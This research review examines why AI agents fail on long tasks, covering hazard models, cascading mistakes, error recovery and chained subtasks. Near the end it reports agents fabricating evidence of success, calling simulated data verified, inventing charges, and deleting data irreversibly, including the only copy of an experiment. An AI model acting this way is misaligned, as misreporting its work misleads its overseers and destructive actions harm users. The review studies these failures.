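If the hazard is constant (k = 1), two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If k is 2, both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on tasks of an hour and 25 minutes. Comparing the curve for both runs succeeding with the curve for a single run gives an estimate of k.

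The difference is large enough to measure. For a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, two runs on the same task at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. More agreement between runs means that tasks differ more in difficulty. Those differences explain more of the apparent fall in hazard, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply to produce the same overall curve.

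### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of k describes what happens within a task only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task made of the same steps. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If it holds, success on one-hour tasks shows how many runs of a two-hour task are still on course after an hour, but not otherwise.

The prefix assumption can make the hazard appear to rise during a run when it is constant. Suppose an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 60% of twenty-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 90% of runs on the twenty-step tasks get through the first ten steps, and only two-thirds of those get through the next ten, so the hazard rises sharply. But the agent would have the same completion rates if its risk of failure were a constant 1.05% per step on ten-step tasks and a constant 2.5% per step on twenty-step tasks.

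Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. If each instance of a task gets no easier when it is made longer, data on task completion always fit some model in which the prefix assumption holds, so no statistical method can determine from such data whether the assumption is true. Completion rates can refute it only in special cases, such as when a longer task has a higher success rate than a shorter one. In the example above, a record of which runs were still correct at step ten would distinguish the two cases, because the share on the long tasks would be 90% in one and 77% in the other.

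METR's choice of long tasks gives a particular reason to doubt the assumption. METR wants long tasks that cannot easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. An hour spent debugging a complex system may well be harder than a one-hour task, even at the start, because there is more to read and keep track of.

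### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task where every step could be checked. A model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, then had to compute each new value by multiplying the previous one by one coefficient and adding another. All values stayed between 0 and 9. The 24-step version of each problem was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

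In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task was 24 steps long, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task was 48 steps long, even though those 24 steps were identical. Its success rate on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 of the problems, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

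Three further experiments used new problems, and Zhao fixed the plans for all four experiments in advance. The gap on Qwen3-8B was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points in the repeats. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Zhao used lengths of 48 and 96 because the model made too few errors on shorter tasks. The gap on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points. Some of this gap came from long runs that gave no readable answer, but it would still have been at least 22.8 points if all those runs had been right.

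The extra difficulty came largely from the input. The 48-step task had longer lists of coefficients and also asked for more values. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the models the long lists in some runs but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for nearly all of the gap, although they added just 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and most of the rest appeared when the model also had to produce more values. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.4 times as much, so it is unclear whether the model had more trouble finding the right coefficient or went wrong because its reasoning was longer.

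The hazard also rose within runs, at least on some problems. This conclusion does not depend on the prefix assumption, because it comes from comparing the first and second halves of the same runs. If the second half of the 48-step task had been no riskier than the first, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. For gpt-oss-20b on its 96-step task, the difference was 13 points. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on a short task.

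So both explanations were partly true on this task. The early steps were harder in a long task than in a short one, and the later steps were riskier than the early ones. An estimate based only on completed tasks combines the two effects. In one experiment, the estimated shape was 7.5 with that approach and 4.2 when the same method was applied within runs.

However, this task is very different from an agent's work. Zhao tested two fairly small models on a single kind of arithmetic, without tools or feedback. Unlike these models, an agent that can run its code has chances to discover a wrong value. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly in a simple case, which is enough to undermine it as a default, but they do not show how badly it fails on software tasks.

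### METR's data again

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's published results, which came in two overlapping releases of 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so there was no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. Among the leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes), the interval lay entirely above 1 for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. The median estimates for these models correspond to shapes of about 2.6 and 1.9, respectively.

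Taken at face value, this reverses the conclusion Ord drew from Hamilton's fits. Other work on the same data has found similar results. Zhao cites an anonymous conference submission that used a different method and also found corrected shape parameters (k) above 1. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría compares horizons for one success with horizons for four successes out of four. Under Zhao's model, the preprint's averages imply a k of about 1.6.

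The result is fragile, though, partly because it depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured times, the interval was above 1 for three of the five leading models in the older release and for none of the ten in the newer one. The analysis also assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. Runs launched together might fail together because a server went down, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The interval stayed above 1 for all five leading models in the older release. In the newer release, only five leading models had enough such pairs, and the interval stayed above 1 for three of them.

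Most importantly, k describes the hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption holds. Without that assumption, a k of 2 might mean that the difficulty of METR's tasks grows faster than their length, while an agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task. Zhao's arithmetic experiments showed a violation of the assumption in the direction that would inflate k.

METR's curve therefore predicts reasonably well how often an agent will complete a task of a given length, at least near the agent's 50% horizon and on similar tasks. It doesn't show when in a run the agent is likely to fail. Hamilton's shapes are not good evidence that reviewers should check the first hour of an agent's work more closely than the tenth, and Zhao's estimates are only slightly better evidence that they should check the tenth more closely.

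Zhao also cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, who argues that the constant-rate, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar concludes that which account is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast about high reliability. He recommends that evaluators report each task's success rate separately and build realistic tasks in several lengths. Zhao adds that they should use tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance.

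## Does one mistake cause the next?

One mistake can cause the next. When researchers keep a task the same and change only the mistakes in a model's record of its work, later steps often get worse. But the clearest evidence comes from models doing artificial tasks without reasoning before they answer. For newer models, the evidence that mistakes in general lead to more mistakes is weaker than the evidence that a false belief about what has already happened leads to failure. Ordinary records of agents' runs cannot settle the question, because a hard task can produce one error after another even when none causes the next.

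### Hard tasks look like cascades

For software engineering, Rahman and colleagues report an error rate of 3.0% after a right step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Mistakes causing more mistakes could explain this gap, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce almost the same figures. If an agent gets 45% of steps wrong on one task in ten and 0.5% wrong on the rest, its error rate is about 3% after a right step and 41% after a wrong one, even if no error affects any other.

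The same problem affects the evidence on retries. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a failed attempt contaminates the next one if it stays in the agent's context, the text the model can see. The evidence comes from Verdent, a commercial coding agent, which solved 76.1% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to contamination and calculates that a failed attempt multiplies the error rate per step by 7.1.

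However, Verdent would have the same two scores without any contamination if there were 18.8% of issues it could never solve and it solved each of the others on about 94% of attempts. Agents that start every retry afresh fall even further below the success rate that independent attempts would give. USEagent, for example, solved 49.5% of issues within five attempts, not the expected 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could equally explain Verdent's.

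Comparing runs of one model on one task removes differences between tasks, but some parts of the task may still be harder than others. Every run might go wrong around the same difficult file, for example. Only an experiment that changes a past mistake and leaves the rest of the run alone can rule that out.

### Changing only the history

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a task simple enough to score at every turn. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and answered with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest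 were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If a model wrote 57 instead of 47 and the next word was worth 5, an answer of 62 counted as right. A fall in this score therefore means the model was making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

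The score did fall as runs went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the longer context caused some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Task difficulty cannot explain this effect, because only the history changed.

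Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. They still performed worse as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were if anything more susceptible to this effect.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Models use the same ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why size does not help.

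The researchers also searched other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that was simply unable to do the task might also keep repeating its mistakes.

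### Models that reason first

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the model to treat each turn afresh.

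The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, so presumably they added up all the words again. An agent can redo its work like this only if it still has the original information. Asking Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results.

Qwen3 is only one family of models, the running sum is only one task, and reasoning does not help equally on all tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some problems that reward step-by-step calculation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

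In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of conversation history that included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In each conversation, a user revealed the instructions for a task piece by piece. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

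The researchers then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once, and blanked one of its replies at a time. Most of these edits changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of the improvement was probably luck, since the conversations were chosen for their bad results and each was retried about six times. But on a subset run with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than replaying the conversation unchanged. So a model's earlier replies seem to do little harm on average, though a single reply can occasionally do a lot. The experiment did not separate mistaken replies from correct ones, so it is not a direct replication of self-conditioning.

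### Copied mistakes

A mistake can also make later steps wrong without making the model any worse at them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger, one record per step, and number each record. With reasoning turned off, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history, around step 100, by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before each later step, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

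Copying earlier mistakes can make a few slips look like thousands of errors. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the count eventually went wrong in all 20 runs, and 63% of lines had a wrong number. Yet the chance of a first slip was only about 0.7% per step.

Small models also copy actions that have just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When a model had four possible actions, its chance of choosing the failing one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the failed call and its error message were in the context. About 83% of the effect remained when the message gave no hint of whether the call had worked, so most of the effect came from the text of the call itself, not from a failure to understand the error message. The size of the effect may differ in leading models, which are far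 larger.

### Streaks in realistic work

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for cascades of errors in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. Each of 22 models had attempted every task three times, and Lee focused on the 515 model-task pairs with both successes and failures. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. After a call to any other tool, the chance that the next call was also non-canonical was 22.7 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 18.1%.

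Lee compared calls within the same run, which controls for the model, the task and how often that run used unusual tools overall, so a simple mix of easy and hard tasks cannot explain the result. But Lee did not control for what the agent was doing at the time. An agent that reads five web pages with an unusual tool makes five unusual calls in a row, even if each call is sensible. Unusual calls are also not necessarily mistakes, and the effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). So although the study is good evidence that unusual choices come in streaks, it is weak evidence that one mistake causes the next.

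Lee also argues that agents drift into failure gradually, because successful and failed runs used similar tools for the first half. However, comparing tool names would miss many early mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong colleague. Wang and colleagues, who had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, found instead that the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically followed after another two-thirds of the run.

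### False beliefs in long runs

Some long runs end in a complete breakdown. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents managed a simulated vending business. All the models had trouble staying coherent, and even the most capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly. Typically, an agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived early, and then went off on a tangent, got stuck in a loop or abandoned the business. Models generally stagnated well after their memory had filled up, so a full memory was not the direct cause. *Beyond pass@1* calls this kind of breakdown a "meltdown", in which an agent goes from coherent but wrong behavior to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results.

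The order of events in Vending-Bench suggests that the false belief caused the collapse, but no one tested this by planting the belief. The models in the benchmark are also too old to show whether current models still break down this way. There is better evidence that newer models remain vulnerable to false beliefs about their own work.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They paused an agent just after it had changed a database, for example by sending an email. They then varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there and completed the task this often:

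| State of the database | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 45% | 28% |
| Change made | 38% | 49% |

The models did better when the record was true. When the change was missing from the database, a false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points, although the task and the database were the same. In six of the eight models that the researchers eventually tested, the report's effect clearly depended on the state of the database. False reports of failure also did harm. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure and in 4% after a true report of success. If the row were a payment, the customer would pay twice. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure message stated that no data had changed.

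Changing a single action can also rescue a run that would otherwise fail. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied 62 failed runs by small models doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. For each run, another model chose one action to replace, and the original agent continued from there. With the best of 13 models choosing, the success rate was 51.3 points higher than when the agent repeated its original action at the same point. This does not prove that the original action caused the later errors, because the replacement may have helped by turning up a fact the agent had missed. The researchers also selected runs that failed consistently, so the figure does not apply to agents' failures in general.

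### Should an agent's context be cleared?

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". The experiments support the narrower claim that removing mistakes from the context can help if the agent no longer needs to know about them, but can do harm if their effects remain.

In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for longer when they could see only the last few turns. This works because each step requires only the latest total and the next word. But the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" would need to remember the change to undo it.

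Deleting a failed attempt can also lead the agent to repeat it, because a model in the same situation tends to make the same choice. When Gumaan removed the failed call and let the model try again from a clean context, it repeated the exact call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the context, and it did not complete more tasks. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase in the model's tendency to repeat it.

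Pakhomov and colleagues tested how editing an agent's history affects GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in a task where the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan. At 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value, they let one of the two models continue and measured what share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, ended up right. With the original history, the models got 50% right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while an uninformative note of the same length gave 51%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, but leaving the wrong one in the grid, lowered it to 44%.

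Most of the loss came from the other squares, where hiding the mistake should have helped if seeing it were the main cause of further mistakes. This does not refute self-conditioning, because one mistake is much less of a pattern than a history full of them. But it is a reason not to remove a mistake from an agent's history before fixing the mistake itself. The helpful note also requires somebody to know the correct value. A warning that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect.

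Restarting a run avoids some of these problems, but there is little direct evidence on how much it helps. Lee projects that if the third of runs with the least typical tool use were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. Lee did not restart any runs, and the figure assumes that restarted runs would use tools as successful runs do. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of them, and that in 56 others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

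## How often do agents notice and repair their mistakes?

Agents repair many of their mistakes within two or three steps when a screen or an error message immediately shows that something has gone wrong. They repair far fewer mistakes that leave everything looking normal, such as false assumptions or flawed plans. Published repair rates range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because researchers define mistakes differently and study different runs.

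### Slips

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted errors of every size. They collected 1,259 runs, successful and failed, of agents using a desktop or a web browser. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help (55% of those on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks). One agent, for example, typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed a step later and reopened the airline's site. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78.

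On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%. Most of the agents in this and the following studies date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

Agents can repair errors and still fail the task. Agents that repaired all their errors completed the task in 60% of runs. Those that repaired only some completed it in 18%, no better than the 21% for those that repaired none.

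Agents also often repair their mistakes in successful command-line runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) found a similar share, about three-quarters, among the successful runs of a much smaller model. If a single error always made a run fail, as the independent-step model assumes, most of these successful runs would have failed.

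### Serious mistakes

Rahman and colleagues defined mistakes much more strictly. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent made a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. They applied this definition to 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 on BixBench, a set of biology data analyses.

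Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. A third annotator settled disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also labelled every step as correct or incorrect, building on existing datasets. They released 1,423 labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

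Agents made at least one serious mistake in 1,122 runs and still solved the task in 30.5% of them. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% on Terminal-Bench. Three-quarters of the runs with a mistake came from Terminal-Bench, so the overall rate mostly reflects terminal work. The paper calls the Terminal-Bench tasks "computer use", although the agents type commands and do not click on anything.

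The paper's percentages imply that software engineering runs without a labelled mistake succeeded about 77% of the time, only five percentage points more than runs with one. On Terminal-Bench, about half of the runs without a labelled mistake succeeded, compared with 19% of those with one. Annotators could not identify a single step as the turning point in 43% of all failed runs, or in half of the failed software engineering runs. A labelled mistake was therefore a weak predictor of failure in software engineering. The agents may have repaired most of their serious mistakes, or the labels may have missed much of what decided the outcome.

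Terminal agents made mistakes in streaks, as software agents did. Their next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. An AI judge attributed 42% of the mistakes in the first third of failed runs to an earlier mistake, and 61% of those in the last third. As before, hard tasks could explain some of this.

Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery results as directional, and some of the paper's counts conflict. For example, they report choosing 600 software runs for the benchmark from a collection of 565.

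### Noticing is not enough

In 38.5% of the runs with a serious mistake, the agent never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents did notice, it was usually because an error message appeared. Without one, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures come from AI judges that read the agents' reasoning.

However, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. (This is slightly above the 72% for all runs, probably because the judges could assess only runs with visible reasoning.) Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they had not. Pooling the two groups would make noticing look harmful, because terminal agents noticed more often and recovered less often.

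Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they could run tests. A failing test reveals an error even if the agent believes the code is correct, and a passing test confirms the fix, so an agent can repair a bug without realizing which earlier decision caused it. Terminal commands also return output, but it seldom shows whether the whole task was done correctly.

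In one run from the study by Zhao and colleagues, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the site to the project and the system reported that there was no project there.

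Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The software tasks were easier for these agents even in runs without a serious mistake, and nobody removed the tests to see whether the agents would recover less often.

Older research on self-correction suggests the same. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models did not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and recommended feedback such as the results of running code. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models struggled to find errors but could correct them when given their location. Both papers predate today's agents, which can do much more to test their own work.

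Agents also have to act on feedback. Zhao and colleagues found that visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from the counting method, because in failed runs the researchers counted only responses made before the point after which they saw no successful repair. That point typically came around step 12, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16.

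### Evidence that agents ignored

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 others, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

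The first fault typically occurred early in a run, so the agents had plenty of time to correct it. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the fault, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form.

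Agents do sometimes repair their mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and a run in which the agents had removed the fault would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs and found about 430 that contained a repair. Even some of the failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues contained repairs. In 11 of those failed runs, the fault that led to failure came later than the step human annotators had blamed, usually because the agents had already repaired the error at that step.

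The researchers also have no measure of how well Claude, their annotator, agrees with people using the same protocol. In 59% of the 88 runs with a human-labelled decisive step, Claude placed the first fault within one step of it, but "first fault" and "decisive step" are defined differently. Contradictory evidence is also easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed.

### Finding a mistake and undoing it

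Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested which part of repairing a mistake agents find difficult. They took 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks, most of which involved several applications. In each run, they identified the decisive error and repaired any unrelated earlier slips. They then replayed the runs to 2,250 starting points, between 0 and 25 steps after the error, and let the same model continue from each.

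The models recognized that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of their starting points, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the test with hints. The table shows how often the three strongest models then completed the task.

| Hint | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| An error has occurred | 28% | 30% | 18% |
| Where the error occurred and what kind it was | 42% | 41% | 31% |

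Telling agents where the error was helped much more than telling them only that there was one, which fits the finding from 2023. Even with the location, they failed more often than not. On tasks where the agent had moved to another application since the error, it returned to the application where the error began in 33% of runs without the location hint and 93% with it. About one in ten of the runs that returned there succeeded, with or without the hint, so the hint did not make agents better at the repair itself.

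The type of mistake also mattered. When the models took over immediately after the error and had no hint, 33 of their 48 recoveries were from slips in execution, such as a misclick or a typing error, and none were from flawed plans. In one run, an agent that was supposed to review subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and invented the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post would have left the memo wrong.

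These rates also understate how often agents repair their mistakes in ordinary work, because the starting points come only from failed runs. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch, and the rates exclude any mistakes it repaired in those runs.

The data support a gradual decline in unaided recovery better than a sudden collapse. Hu and colleagues emphasize that recovery fell to zero 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of the error was no longer among the 20 that the agent could see. But the published percentages imply that there were only seven starting points at 25 steps for Claude Opus 4.8 and at most four for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 had recovered from two of 11 starting points at 20 steps, and at that rate it would fail all seven about a quarter of the time by chance.

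Many desktop errors require an agent to undo something. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately by taking successful runs, pushing the agent off course partway through, and checking whether it could restore the earlier state. A restoration counted if the state looked the same as before and replaying the rest of the original actions still completed the task. Agents rarely restored the state on their own. Explicitly telling them to do so raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points, so they had some ability that they did not normally use. This is a narrow test of repair, because an agent that fixed the problem without going back would fail it.

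Being able to restore an earlier state did not clearly help agents complete whole tasks. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure to normal work, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while that of EvoCUA-32B, a smaller model trained for desktop tasks, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages two evaluations, and both changes are small enough to be noise. The researchers suggest that weak models can do worse with recovery because they restore the wrong state and then act as if it were the right one.

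Agents sometimes undo their own repairs. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, gave some agents a plan to help them. On tasks that involved calling software tools, agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Even when the test software had made the correction, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Recovery can also take many calls to the model. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls for each complete recovery, while the much older Llama-3.3-70B needed 415.

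### Failures that look finished

Failed runs often end on a correct step even when an earlier mistake was never repaired. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. (The caption of the paper's chart gives 83.5%.) Much of this share comes from runs with no labelled mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Excluding those runs, the share is about 72%, so a reviewer who checked only the last step would still miss most of the remaining failures.

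Some agents claim success when they have failed. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the agent began fabricating at or after the point from which it never recovered. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In another 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and these attempts took up 39% of the steps agents wasted after their runs were lost.

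Successful runs can also contain harm that the agent never repaired. Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. An AI judge considered all 65 unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. It found that the agent had acknowledged the risk in only 3%. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

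Few of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, but the count ranged from 3 to 14 depending on the judge. Annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, so the step labels did little to identify them. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### AI judges also miss mistakes

Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in another agent's run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software engineering, finding 27%, and GPT-5.5 did best on Terminal-Bench, finding 32%. The models did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found 63%. Their answers were often close to the right step. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of flawed runs but came within three steps in 49%.

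The judges' higher scores for detecting whether a run contained any mistake may largely reflect how many runs were flawed. Their best F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of the runs it flags that are flawed, were 70% in software engineering and 88% on Terminal-Bench. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 68% and 86%. In software engineering, five of the six judges scored below 68%. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, but about two-fifths of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the flawed runs.

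Training can improve models' ability to notice mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on their labelled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for single attempts by the best agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain over the best single agent was much smaller, from 76.8% to 78.0%.

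### Old mistakes are harder to repair

In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, an agent has the same chance of repairing a mistake at every step. If that chance were 25%, only about 6% of mistakes would remain after ten steps. In contrast, the desktop agents studied by Duan and colleagues made half of their repairs within two steps, but 45% of their errors remained when the run ended.

A mixture of easily fixed and rarely fixed mistakes would produce this pattern, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall. Agents quickly fix a misclick or a rejected command, so the mistakes that remain after ten steps are mostly ones they rarely fix, such as false beliefs and flawed plans. Agents can therefore correct their mistakes where tests or error messages keep exposing them, but still hold a false belief until the end of a run unless something outside their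 own reasoning shows them where it began.

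## When subtasks are chained together, do their success rates multiply?

The success rates of chained subtasks usually do not multiply. The most direct test of the independent-step model is to measure how often agents complete each part of a task alone, multiply those rates, and compare the product with how often agents complete the whole task. In some published tests the whole-task success rate is far higher than the product, and in others it is far lower. The result depends mainly on whether the whole task requires every part and whether a part becomes harder within a longer task.

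### Twenty subtasks in a row

*APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman, includes a test of this kind with agents. It uses 13 simulated software services, called worlds. Each world has up to 20 subtasks in a fixed order, and each subtask starts from the state in which the previous one ended. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and report the latest reading. Agents attempted every subtask alone, and also attempted chains made of the first two subtasks in a world, the first three, and so on up to the full sequence. Each of 19 models made five attempts at each task.

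The models passed 92.9% of the subtasks when they attempted each one separately. To predict a model's success rate on a chain, the researchers multiplied its success rates on the subtasks in that world, so differences between models or worlds could not create a gap between the predicted and observed rates. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted rate (84.4%) and the observed rate (84.3%) agreed overall, although large differences in individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the researchers predicted 41.4% and observed 74.4%.

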